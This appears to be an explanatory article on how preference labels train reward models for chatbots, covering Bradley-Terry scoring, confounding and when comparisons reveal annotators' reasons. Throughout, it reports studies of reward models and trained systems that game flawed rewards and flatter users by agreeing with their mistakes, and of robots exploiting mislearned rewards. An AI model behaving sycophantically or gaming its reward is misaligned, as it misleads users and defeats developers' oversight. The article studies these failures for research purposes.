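# Separating what annotators rewarded from why they rewarded it in preference data

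## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of quality. Usually, an annotator, either a person or a model used in place of a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and a large collection of labels is a preference dataset. Developers use the labels to build a reward model, which automatically scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

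A preference label shows which response won, but not why. The language model's behaviour on prompts that no annotator saw depends on which features of the winning responses the training rewarded. A feature is any describable property, such as accuracy, length or tone. Guesses about why a response won can easily be wrong, because a feature may predict approval without causing it, and even one that did cause approval may not be a good reason for it.

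The method is old for this field but still in use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data in the training corpus, and chats that users flag with the thumbs buttons may also be used in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models as unknown.

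### How developers collect comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early set-up at Anthropic in which crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two. Picking a response therefore meant approval in one dataset and disapproval in the other, so the choices can't be interpreted without the instructions the workers were given.

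Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred one response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. As a result, a worker who found one response vastly better left the same label as a worker who found it somewhat better.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's researchers had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. This saves labour, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent opinions. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

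Annotators also often disagree. The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, where random choice would give 50%. Some of this disagreement must be carelessness and some of it real difference in taste, but a single label looks the same either way. A response can also win without being good, because, as Lambert points out, every response in a comparison may be wrong.

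### From comparisons to a score, and from the score to a chatbot

A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number instead of text. To fit that number to a pile of choices, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives it in a few lines. Give each item a positive strength p, and let A beat B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network can put out any number, including a negative one, so write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. The formula then becomes

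P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In Lambert's example, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A is that the atmosphere scatters shorter wavelengths more than longer ones, and response B is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The predicted probability that an annotator picks A is then sigmoid(2 − 1), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the responses their contractors wrote averaged zero.

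Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator picks A and about 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Picking B pulls the two scores together much more strongly than picking A pushes them apart.

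Reward models trained on preference labels predict people's choices well. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two responses' scores matched how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring one, and the match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of people outside the training groups almost as well as those of people inside them (69.6% against 72.4%). But both tests measure only how well a model predicts which response people choose, so a model could pass them while scoring responses on a feature that no annotator cared about, as long as that feature correlated with one they did care about.

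Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the language model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a language model under pressure to score highly can find responses that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues saw something similar: scores stopped being trustworthy once training pushed them far beyond the range in the data.

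*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the two-step recipe as the usual one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes two variants. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by written principles, replacing some of the human annotators. Direct methods such as DPO do without a separate reward model and treat the language model's own probabilities as an implicit score. Both variants still reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser for training.

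### One bit, many explanations

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so the label carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if the outcome was predictable. If the winner could have been predicted with 90% confidence, the label carries a little under half a bit.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little a preference label records with the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for storing toys. In every comparison, the annotator sees the arm handle a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the large red one. The annotator cares about size, but colour explains every label just as well, so a reward model that uses only colour makes no errors on the training data.

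Suppose a reward model scores a box by adding a weight *s* if it is large and a weight *c* if it is red. The large red box then scores s + c, the small blue one scores 0, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference, s + c. If training arrives at a sum of 4, size could account for all of it (s = 4, c = 0), colour could (s = 0, c = 4), or each could account for half (s = 2, c = 2). All three reward models predict the large red box with probability 0.98, and they have the same training loss. But their predictions differ for a large *blue* box beside a small *red* one. The difference between the scores is then s − c, and the probability of picking the large box is 0.98, 0.02 and 0.50 respectively.

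Because the annotator always makes the same choice, more comparisons of the same kind would raise the sum s + c without changing the split between size and colour. A single comparison of a large blue box with a small red one would be more informative about the split than a million repeats. Whether comparisons can reveal reasons depends largely on whether the data contain cases like that.

Features of text seldom line up this perfectly, but they often occur together, even when a computer program supplies the label. Lambert describes pairs that developers build automatically by prompting a model twice, once with a constraint and once without. In one example, the constrained prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and the poem that follows this rule gets the preferred label. The rule behind the label is known, but the unconstrained poem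 was also worse as a poem, so a reward model could learn from this pair either to check first letters or to favour better poetry.

Human annotators' preferences have many more possible explanations. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the factors combined into a single number, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they use.

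### Three meanings of "why"

So far "why" has meant roughly "because of which feature". People who ask why an annotator chose a response may want to know which feature, if different, would have changed the choice, what reason the annotator gives, or what reason would justify the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out a similar distinction from the philosophy of action. *Explanatory* reasons explain why somebody acted, *motivating* reasons are the considerations in the light of which they acted, and *normative* reasons count in favour of the action. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so this is not a normative reason. The explanatory reason is that he *believes* she has been unfaithful. In the entry's other example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact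 that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for it and the minister's motivating reason, but a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

The distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons fits annotation closely but not perfectly. If changing a feature of a response would have changed the annotator's choice, that feature is one of the explanatory reasons, even if the annotator never considered it. Lambert's textbook mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has an outsized influence on the preference, but hardly any annotators would give that as a reason. When annotators write down their reasons, they are reporting motivating reasons, and those reports can be mistaken.

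A chatbot example can separate all three. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful". Suppose a user asks how to renew a passport by post. Response A gives the right steps clearly. Response B gives the same steps a little less clearly and adds an official-looking link to a form, but the page does not exist. The annotator picks B and, when asked, explains that B is more thorough.

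Without the link, the annotator would have picked A, so the link explains the choice of B. The annotator's stated reason is thoroughness. Given all the facts, nothing justifies the choice, because A is clearer and B's link is invented. One could defend the annotator, who did not click the link and had no particular reason to suspect it. The Encyclopedia describes a dispute over whether facts that a person could not have known bear on what that person ought to do. This may matter a great deal for judging the annotator, but it matters less for training, since the user who receives the link will click on it regardless of what the annotator could have known.

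Suppose B had also been the more accurate response, but the annotator had still chosen it because it included a link. The label would be correct and would match an expert's label, so checking it that way would reveal no problem. A reward model could still learn from it to favor links.

### Potential outcomes, causal effects and confounders

The claim that the annotator would have picked A without the link is about a comparison that never took place. The pattern Bai and colleagues observed doesn't show whether responses won because they had links or because they were also longer and more detailed. Statisticians use potential outcomes to analyze claims about what would have happened, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the idea to preference labels in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They model the prompt and the two responses as the treatment, as in a medical trial, and the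 label as the outcome. Each annotator has a potential outcome for every pair of responses they might have seen, which is the label they would have given that pair.

In the passport case, the two that matter are the annotator's choice with the link in place and their choice with only the link removed. If picking B counts as 1 and picking A as 0, the causal effect of the link on this annotator is the first outcome minus the second. This annotator picks B with the link and A without it, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. For an annotator who would have picked B either way, the effect is 0. Each annotator sees only one version, so we never observe the other outcome. Asking the same person again does not really solve this, because they will have already made up their mind after reading the first version.

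Researchers therefore usually settle for an average effect. If 70% of a large group would pick B with the link and 45% would pick it without, the link has an average causal effect of 25 percentage points. The same definition applies to a reward model's score, and is easier to use there because the model can score B both with and without the link.

Estimating such an average from how often responses with a feature win can give a badly wrong result when there is a confounder, something that influences both which responses an annotator sees and which one the annotator prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, so they get responses full of jargon, and they also like such responses more than other people do.

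Suppose one user in five is an expert, and experts pick a jargon-heavy response over a plain one 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 30% of the time. Across all users, jargon would win 40% of comparisons. But if experts supply 90% of the dataset's comparisons that include a jargon-heavy response, jargon wins 75% of them. A developer who assumed that figure held for all users would train a chatbot that most of them like less than a plainer one.

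Assigning prompts at random, instead of letting annotators write their own, would make the responses they see independent of their expertise. The figure would then return to 40%, which is correct as an average but wrong for both experts and non-experts.

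## Surface correlates and unwanted causes of approval

Two kinds of feature can mislead a reward model. A surface correlate accompanied approval in the data without causing it, like the red colour of the boxes that the robot arm's annotator chose for their size. An unwanted cause, like the invented link in the passport example, did sway the annotators, but developers do not want to reward it.

Comparing a feature's causal effect on annotators' choices with its causal effect on the reward model's score shows whether the model has learned a surface correlate or an unwanted cause. Changing the feature changes the score in both cases, but it would have changed annotators' choices only if the feature was an unwanted cause. A model that has learned a surface correlate therefore misrepresents what influenced annotators, while one that has learned an unwanted cause represents it accurately.

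A method that finds the true causes of approval will discard surface correlates such as colour but keep flattery, which does cause approval. Suppose annotators choose feedback that praises their business plan over feedback with the same advice and no praise. Removing the reward for praise requires a judgement that praise should not count, which the comparisons don't provide. Reasonable people could disagree, since a little praise may help a nervous beginner. More labels from the same annotators won't settle whether praise should count, though they can help with a surface correlate if the new comparisons separate it from the real cause.

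Technical papers often call both kinds of feature "spurious". *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. "True reward" means what developers want to improve, which may differ from what annotators approve of. Box colour is spurious on this definition, and so is flattery that wins comparisons without improving the response.

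### Robots trained on known preferences

With human annotators, nobody knows for certain what caused each choice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a formula to make the choices. It was the first systematic study of how reward models learn the wrong features from preferences. Similar failures were already known from video games. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes one in CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so software agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

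Tien and colleagues used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a formula for the true reward. The researchers mixed random actions into an expert controller's behavior at rates from zero to 100% and recorded 324 runs. They then used the formula to pick the better run in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons.

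The reward model, a small neural network, learned from these labels without access to the formula. Its inputs included the features the formula used and distractor features that had no influence on the labels. In Reacher, the formula depended only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and the force applied at the joints. The distractors were the arm's angles, its angular velocity and the target's coordinates.

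| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward. In all three tasks, the bad behaviour received a higher learned reward than the good behaviour produced by training on the true reward. In Reacher, the bad behaviour had a learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the good behaviour had a learned reward of 3.4 and a true reward of −5.6.

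The Reacher arm had learned to fold itself up and spin. Speed correlated very slightly with reward in the training runs, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm among runs with similar speeds, but an arm that spins fast enough can get a high score from that weight. Speed was a surface correlate, and the arm performed better as the researchers removed more distractors.

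Feeding failed differently, with the robot moving the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Since the spoon had approached from the front in most training runs, the reward model had learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes it. Distance to the mouth did cause approval, so removing the distractors didn't help. The reward model used the right feature but learned the wrong relationship between that feature and the reward, so this error is neither a surface correlate nor an unwanted cause.

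Nothing the researchers tried on the Itch Scratching task worked, including more data and a larger network, until they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. None of the tasks could reveal an unwanted cause of approval, because the same formula supplied the labels and defined good behaviour.

### What a preference for longer responses could mean

Length is harder to classify. An annotator who picks the longer response may care about thoroughness, in which case length is a by-product and a surface correlate. A hurried annotator may take length as a sign of quality instead of checking the content, which makes it an unwanted cause. Length can also be a legitimate reason for approval, since a parent who asks for a bedtime story may want a long one.

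Annotators in the same dataset can prefer longer responses for different reasons. One may value thoroughness, another may be hurried and rely on length to judge quality, and a third may be a parent who wants a longer story. Padding a response with empty sentences would put off the annotator who values thoroughness but might win over the hurried one. With an hour and a search engine, the hurried annotator might stop relying on length, but the parent would still want the longer story. Lamparth and colleagues note that length can affect approval through several mechanisms at once, so a method that labels whole features as spurious or relevant cannot separate them.

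Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of what reinforcement learning achieves comes down to length. They used three datasets:

- WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions
- Stack, in which upvotes on a technical forum determined the preferred answer
- RLCD, in which a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to one of them.

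Training lengthened the average response on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack. The increase was largest on WebGPT, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then sorted responses into bins of similar length and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The annotators' preference for length can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer WebGPT answers than the length formula did, yet these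 won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model reached the target length by being more descriptive.

The labels only slightly favoured longer responses, which won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the learned reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Most of the reward models' predictions had low confidence, and the confident ones, including those that were wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

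In RLCD, length must be a surface correlate, because the instructions determined the label before either response existed. The WebGPT result is compatible with all three explanations. When Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model may have learned little besides length, or the balancing may have removed information about something annotators wanted.

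### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 marked how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the annotator's choice from those differences. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

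In a regression on 23 features, responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. The regression can't show whether agreement caused approval, because a feature it left out might explain the pattern.

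Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one response agreed convincingly while another corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored below the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

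Crowdworkers tended to choose the explained correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's message, so flattery is an unlikely explanation. They also had no internet access and may have been unable to tell which response was true, in which case persuasive writing was the unwanted cause.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) collected such judgements. Sycophancy raised participants' ratings of response quality (regression coefficient 0.375, standard error 0.093) and their stated likelihood of returning (0.506). It also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to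 repair a relationship. This is good evidence that sycophancy is an unwanted cause of approval.

Annotators could reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that shared mistaken beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons that way. If the conjecture is right, having someone else label the responses would reduce the problem.

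Preference labels may not be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some of it before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because the user objected. Every later version did so to some extent. But the later stages include training models to imitate written examples as well as preference training, so this result alone doesn't show that preference labels are the cause.

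### Confident writing

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of responses directly. They had language models write how-to answers, summaries and product descriptions under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers annotated a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates. The shares of responses marked as containing factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

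| Hidden instruction about tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses had the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. They seem to have relied on the confident tone instead of checking for errors, which makes confidence an unwanted cause of approval. The experiment did not isolate tone perfectly, since the cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers also acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased.

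These were judgements about errors rather than preferences. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues do not conclude which caused the other, because good responses may come across as more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall ratings, though much less than refusals did.

### The same problems in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On school maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a wordy correct one (477 words). The oldest reward model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so much that a concise wrong answer scored above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove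 the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

All five reward models penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong answer to the prompt. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the model at the top of the leaderboard did so in 31%.

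The researchers then tried to remove each bias by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponded to the feature and subtracting it. This reduced the length and hedging biases. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A developer can't simply remove the reward model's use of agreement, because agreement is informative when users are right.

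These tests show what changes a reward model's score but not whether annotators would react the same way, so other researchers compare reward models with people on the same edited responses.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons misses the error

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held out from the same pool as its training data, so a surface correlate predicts approval in both sets.

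An unwanted cause of approval is a worse problem for held-out evaluation than a surface correlate. If flattery swayed the annotators, it also affected the held-out labels, so a reward model that ignored flattery would predict those labels less accurately. A developer who chose between reward models by held-out accuracy would therefore favor models that reward flattery.

Tien and colleagues found that high accuracy can guarantee little about behaviour. When they added errors to their labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In Feeding, a reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true formula than one trained on clean labels when they measured the distance on the original runs, but further away on the runs that reinforcement learning produced.

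Optimisation makes the error worse because it changes how often each response occurs. If training fully maximised the objective from the previous section, it would multiply the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a prompt agree with the user's mistake, and agreement adds one point to the score. With β = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises to 40%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.25 to 93%.

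Shapira and colleagues prove the general result. The average of any behaviour g changes by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance Cov and the average E are both over responses from the model before this training. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with a high value of e^(r/β). The reason for the high score makes no difference, so the result covers surface correlates and unwanted causes alike.

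To see how often this happens in practice, they took many prompts that contained a user's mistake and, for each one, scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

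Removing one feature from the reward can also push the optimisation towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against the reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, with an added penalty for length. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

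Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. This is because the trained model will write other responses, which the test set contains no information about. They recommend examining what the model writes after optimisation, and tracking several features at once along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

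## When comparisons can reveal the reason for a choice

Some sets of comparisons are enough to establish which feature caused approval without further help from the annotators, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out the conditions. If the comparison is the treatment and the label is the outcome, the developer is asking how annotators would choose if they saw a comparison that the dataset may not contain. Whether the developer can learn this from the labels depends more on how they were produced than on how many there are.

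### From recorded labels to the labels people would give

Write t for a comparison (a prompt with two responses) and L(t) for the label an annotator would give it, with 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. The developer wants to know P(L(t) = 1), the share of all annotators who would pick the first response if everybody saw t. The dataset contains only P(L = 1 | T = t), the share among the annotators who actually saw it. The two shares are equal under three assumptions:

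- Consistency: an annotator who sees t records L(t), whatever else is going on. This fails if the label also depends on what the annotator read earlier.
- No unobserved confounding: nothing outside the records influences both which comparison an annotator sees and which response the annotator prefers.
- Overlap: every comparison of interest has some chance of appearing in the data.

The proof is short:

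P(L(t) = 1) = P(L(t) = 1 | T = t) = P(L = 1 | T = t).

Without confounding, the annotators who saw t have the same preferences on average as those who did not, which gives the first equality. Consistency gives the second. Overlap ensures that somebody could have seen t; otherwise the last expression would be undefined.

No text dataset can satisfy overlap if it has to hold for every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume latent sufficiency, which means that a limited set of features, not listed in the dataset, accounts for everything in the text that affects the choice. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features. If only accuracy and tone mattered, the data would need every combination of the two, such as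 curt accurate responses and warm inaccurate ones, but wouldn't need any particular sentence.

This makes the problem manageable, but the reward model now has to learn the features from text, without a column of accuracy ratings. A model that has learned the wrong features may fit the training labels just as well.

### Why only differences between scores can be recovered

Suppose all of these assumptions hold, and so does the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of annotators would pick the first response, then

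r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A developer could add 10 to the score of every response to a medical question and subtract 3 from the score of every response to a request for a poem without changing the predicted choices, because both scores in each comparison would shift by the same amount.

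This is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning, because a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by sending every response that scores below 2 to a human reviewer, because the comparisons provide no basis for such a threshold.

Bradley-Terry also settles the scale of the scores, but only because it treats every comparison as equally noisy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops that assumption and gives each response both an average score and a spread. The paper proves that comparisons then no longer fix the scale. For example, average scores of 1 and 0 with a spread of 1 each give the first response a 76% chance of winning, and so do average scores of 10 and 0 with a spread of 10 each.

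The paper's remedy is a label that records whether a single response clears a fixed threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution, labels at two thresholds are enough to determine their average and standard deviation, which no number of comparisons could do. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1 on the score scale, and 84% of people judge that a response clears the lower one while 50% judge that it clears the upper one. The average and standard deviation must then both be 1.

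### The box example in algebra

The robot arm's annotator, who always preferred the large red box to the small blue one, shows what overlap does for features. Let size be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and suppose that

r = a · size + b · colour.

Each kind of comparison then constrains one combination of the two weights.

| Comparison | Difference between the scores |
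|---|---|
| Large red with small blue | a + b |
| Large blue with small red | a − b |
| Large red with small red | a |
| Large red with large blue | b |

The top row alone can't separate a from b, but the second row helps. If the annotator picks the large blue box over the small red one, a is probably greater than b, and repeating that comparison with many annotators lets us estimate the difference. Suppose the large red box beats the small blue one in 95% of comparisons, and the large blue box beats the small red one in 88%. Then a + b is about 3 and a − b is about 2, so a is about 2.5 and b is about 0.5. These annotators care mainly about size and slightly prefer red.

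The same reasoning applies to any number of features. With ten features, developers need at least ten kinds of comparison whose differences are independent, meaning none can be obtained by adding and subtracting the others.

The solution also relied on the assumption that the effects of size and colour add up. If the annotator likes red on large boxes but not on small ones, the formula needs a third weight, c, for boxes that are both large and red. The 95% figure then fixes a + b + c and the 88% figure still fixes a − b, but two equations cannot determine three unknowns. A comparison between the large red box and the large blue one would supply b + c, which is enough to solve for all three weights. Reward models are neural networks, which can represent many such interactions, so they need much more variety in the data than the two-weight formula suggests.

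### When features are correlated but not identical

In real text, features are rarely as perfectly correlated as they were for the boxes. Imperfect correlation weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. If two features vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, and their weights a and b are small, the comparisons carry (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times as much information about a + b as about a − b. This ratio is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and 19 when their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, developers would therefore need about 19 times as many comparisons to estimate a − b as precisely as a + b.

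Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback to measure the effect on a reward model. This public dataset includes GPT-4's ratings of responses for truthfulness, instruction-following and other qualities. They computed the preference labels from a fixed formula instead of using anyone's choices, so they knew what caused each label. They then varied how strongly truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated in the training data.

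As the correlation between the two features in the training data rose, accuracy barely changed on test data with the same correlation but fell on data where the features occurred in other combinations. A developer who looked only at the first kind of test data would have missed the drop. The test was simplified because it used a fixed formula, which has none of the inconsistencies of human annotators.

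### Annotators who write their own prompts

A dataset can contain every combination of features and still mislead if the people who see one kind of response differ from those who see another. In the earlier example, the medical experts who asked about niche topics also liked jargon. This kind of confounding arises whenever annotators choose what to ask.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested whether participants' identities predicted the topics of the prompts they wrote. After the researchers controlled for conversation type, 11% of the relationships between an identity factor and a topic were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. But people from different backgrounds had many topics in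 common. These results suggest a real but moderate link between who people are and what they ask, which becomes confounding when people who ask about different topics also prefer different answers.

The link is far stronger in HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, because workers asked for help in one half of the data and tried to provoke harmful responses in the other. The objective therefore influenced both the prompts they wrote and the standard they used to judge the responses.

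Pooling the two halves is a problem in itself, because the combined labels don't show which objective lay behind each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) trained reward models on each half and on the combination, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52.4% of the jailbreaks, and the one trained on harmlessness labels did so on 3.7%. The combined model did so on 25.1%, because it had learned a compromise between the two objectives that no annotator had endorsed.

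The obvious remedy is to tell the reward model which objective applied. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether this is enough, using an augmented version of the same data. They varied how closely the type of prompt coincided with the annotator's objective and compared three architectures. The simplest used one network for both objectives. The second had shared layers with a separate output for each objective. The third added an adversarial loss. An auxiliary network predicts the objective from the shared layers' representation of the text, and the loss penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct. This pushes the shared layers towards features that mean the same thing under both objectives.

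Causally inspired designs like these can make reward models more robust, but they still need some mismatched cases in the data, such as a provocative prompt labeled for helpfulness.

If prompt type and objective coincide completely, the box problem returns. No annotator has judged responses to a provocative prompt for helpfulness, so the labels don't show which response someone judging for helpfulness would choose. The adversarial loss may even be counterproductive in this case, because a representation that hides the objective must also hide the prompt type. Adding a few comparisons that break the usual pairing of prompt type and objective would help more than improving the architecture.

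Recording the objective also requires somebody to think of it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that when annotators differ in ways that nobody recorded, even unlimited comparisons of every possible pair cannot always identify the response with the highest average value. Its example is a chatbot that advises students and could mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of students who qualify, while the others lose 1 point because it annoys them. Mentioning the grants gains students 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving the grants out. This can happen without any confounding, because a label shows which response somebody preferred but not how much was at stake for them.

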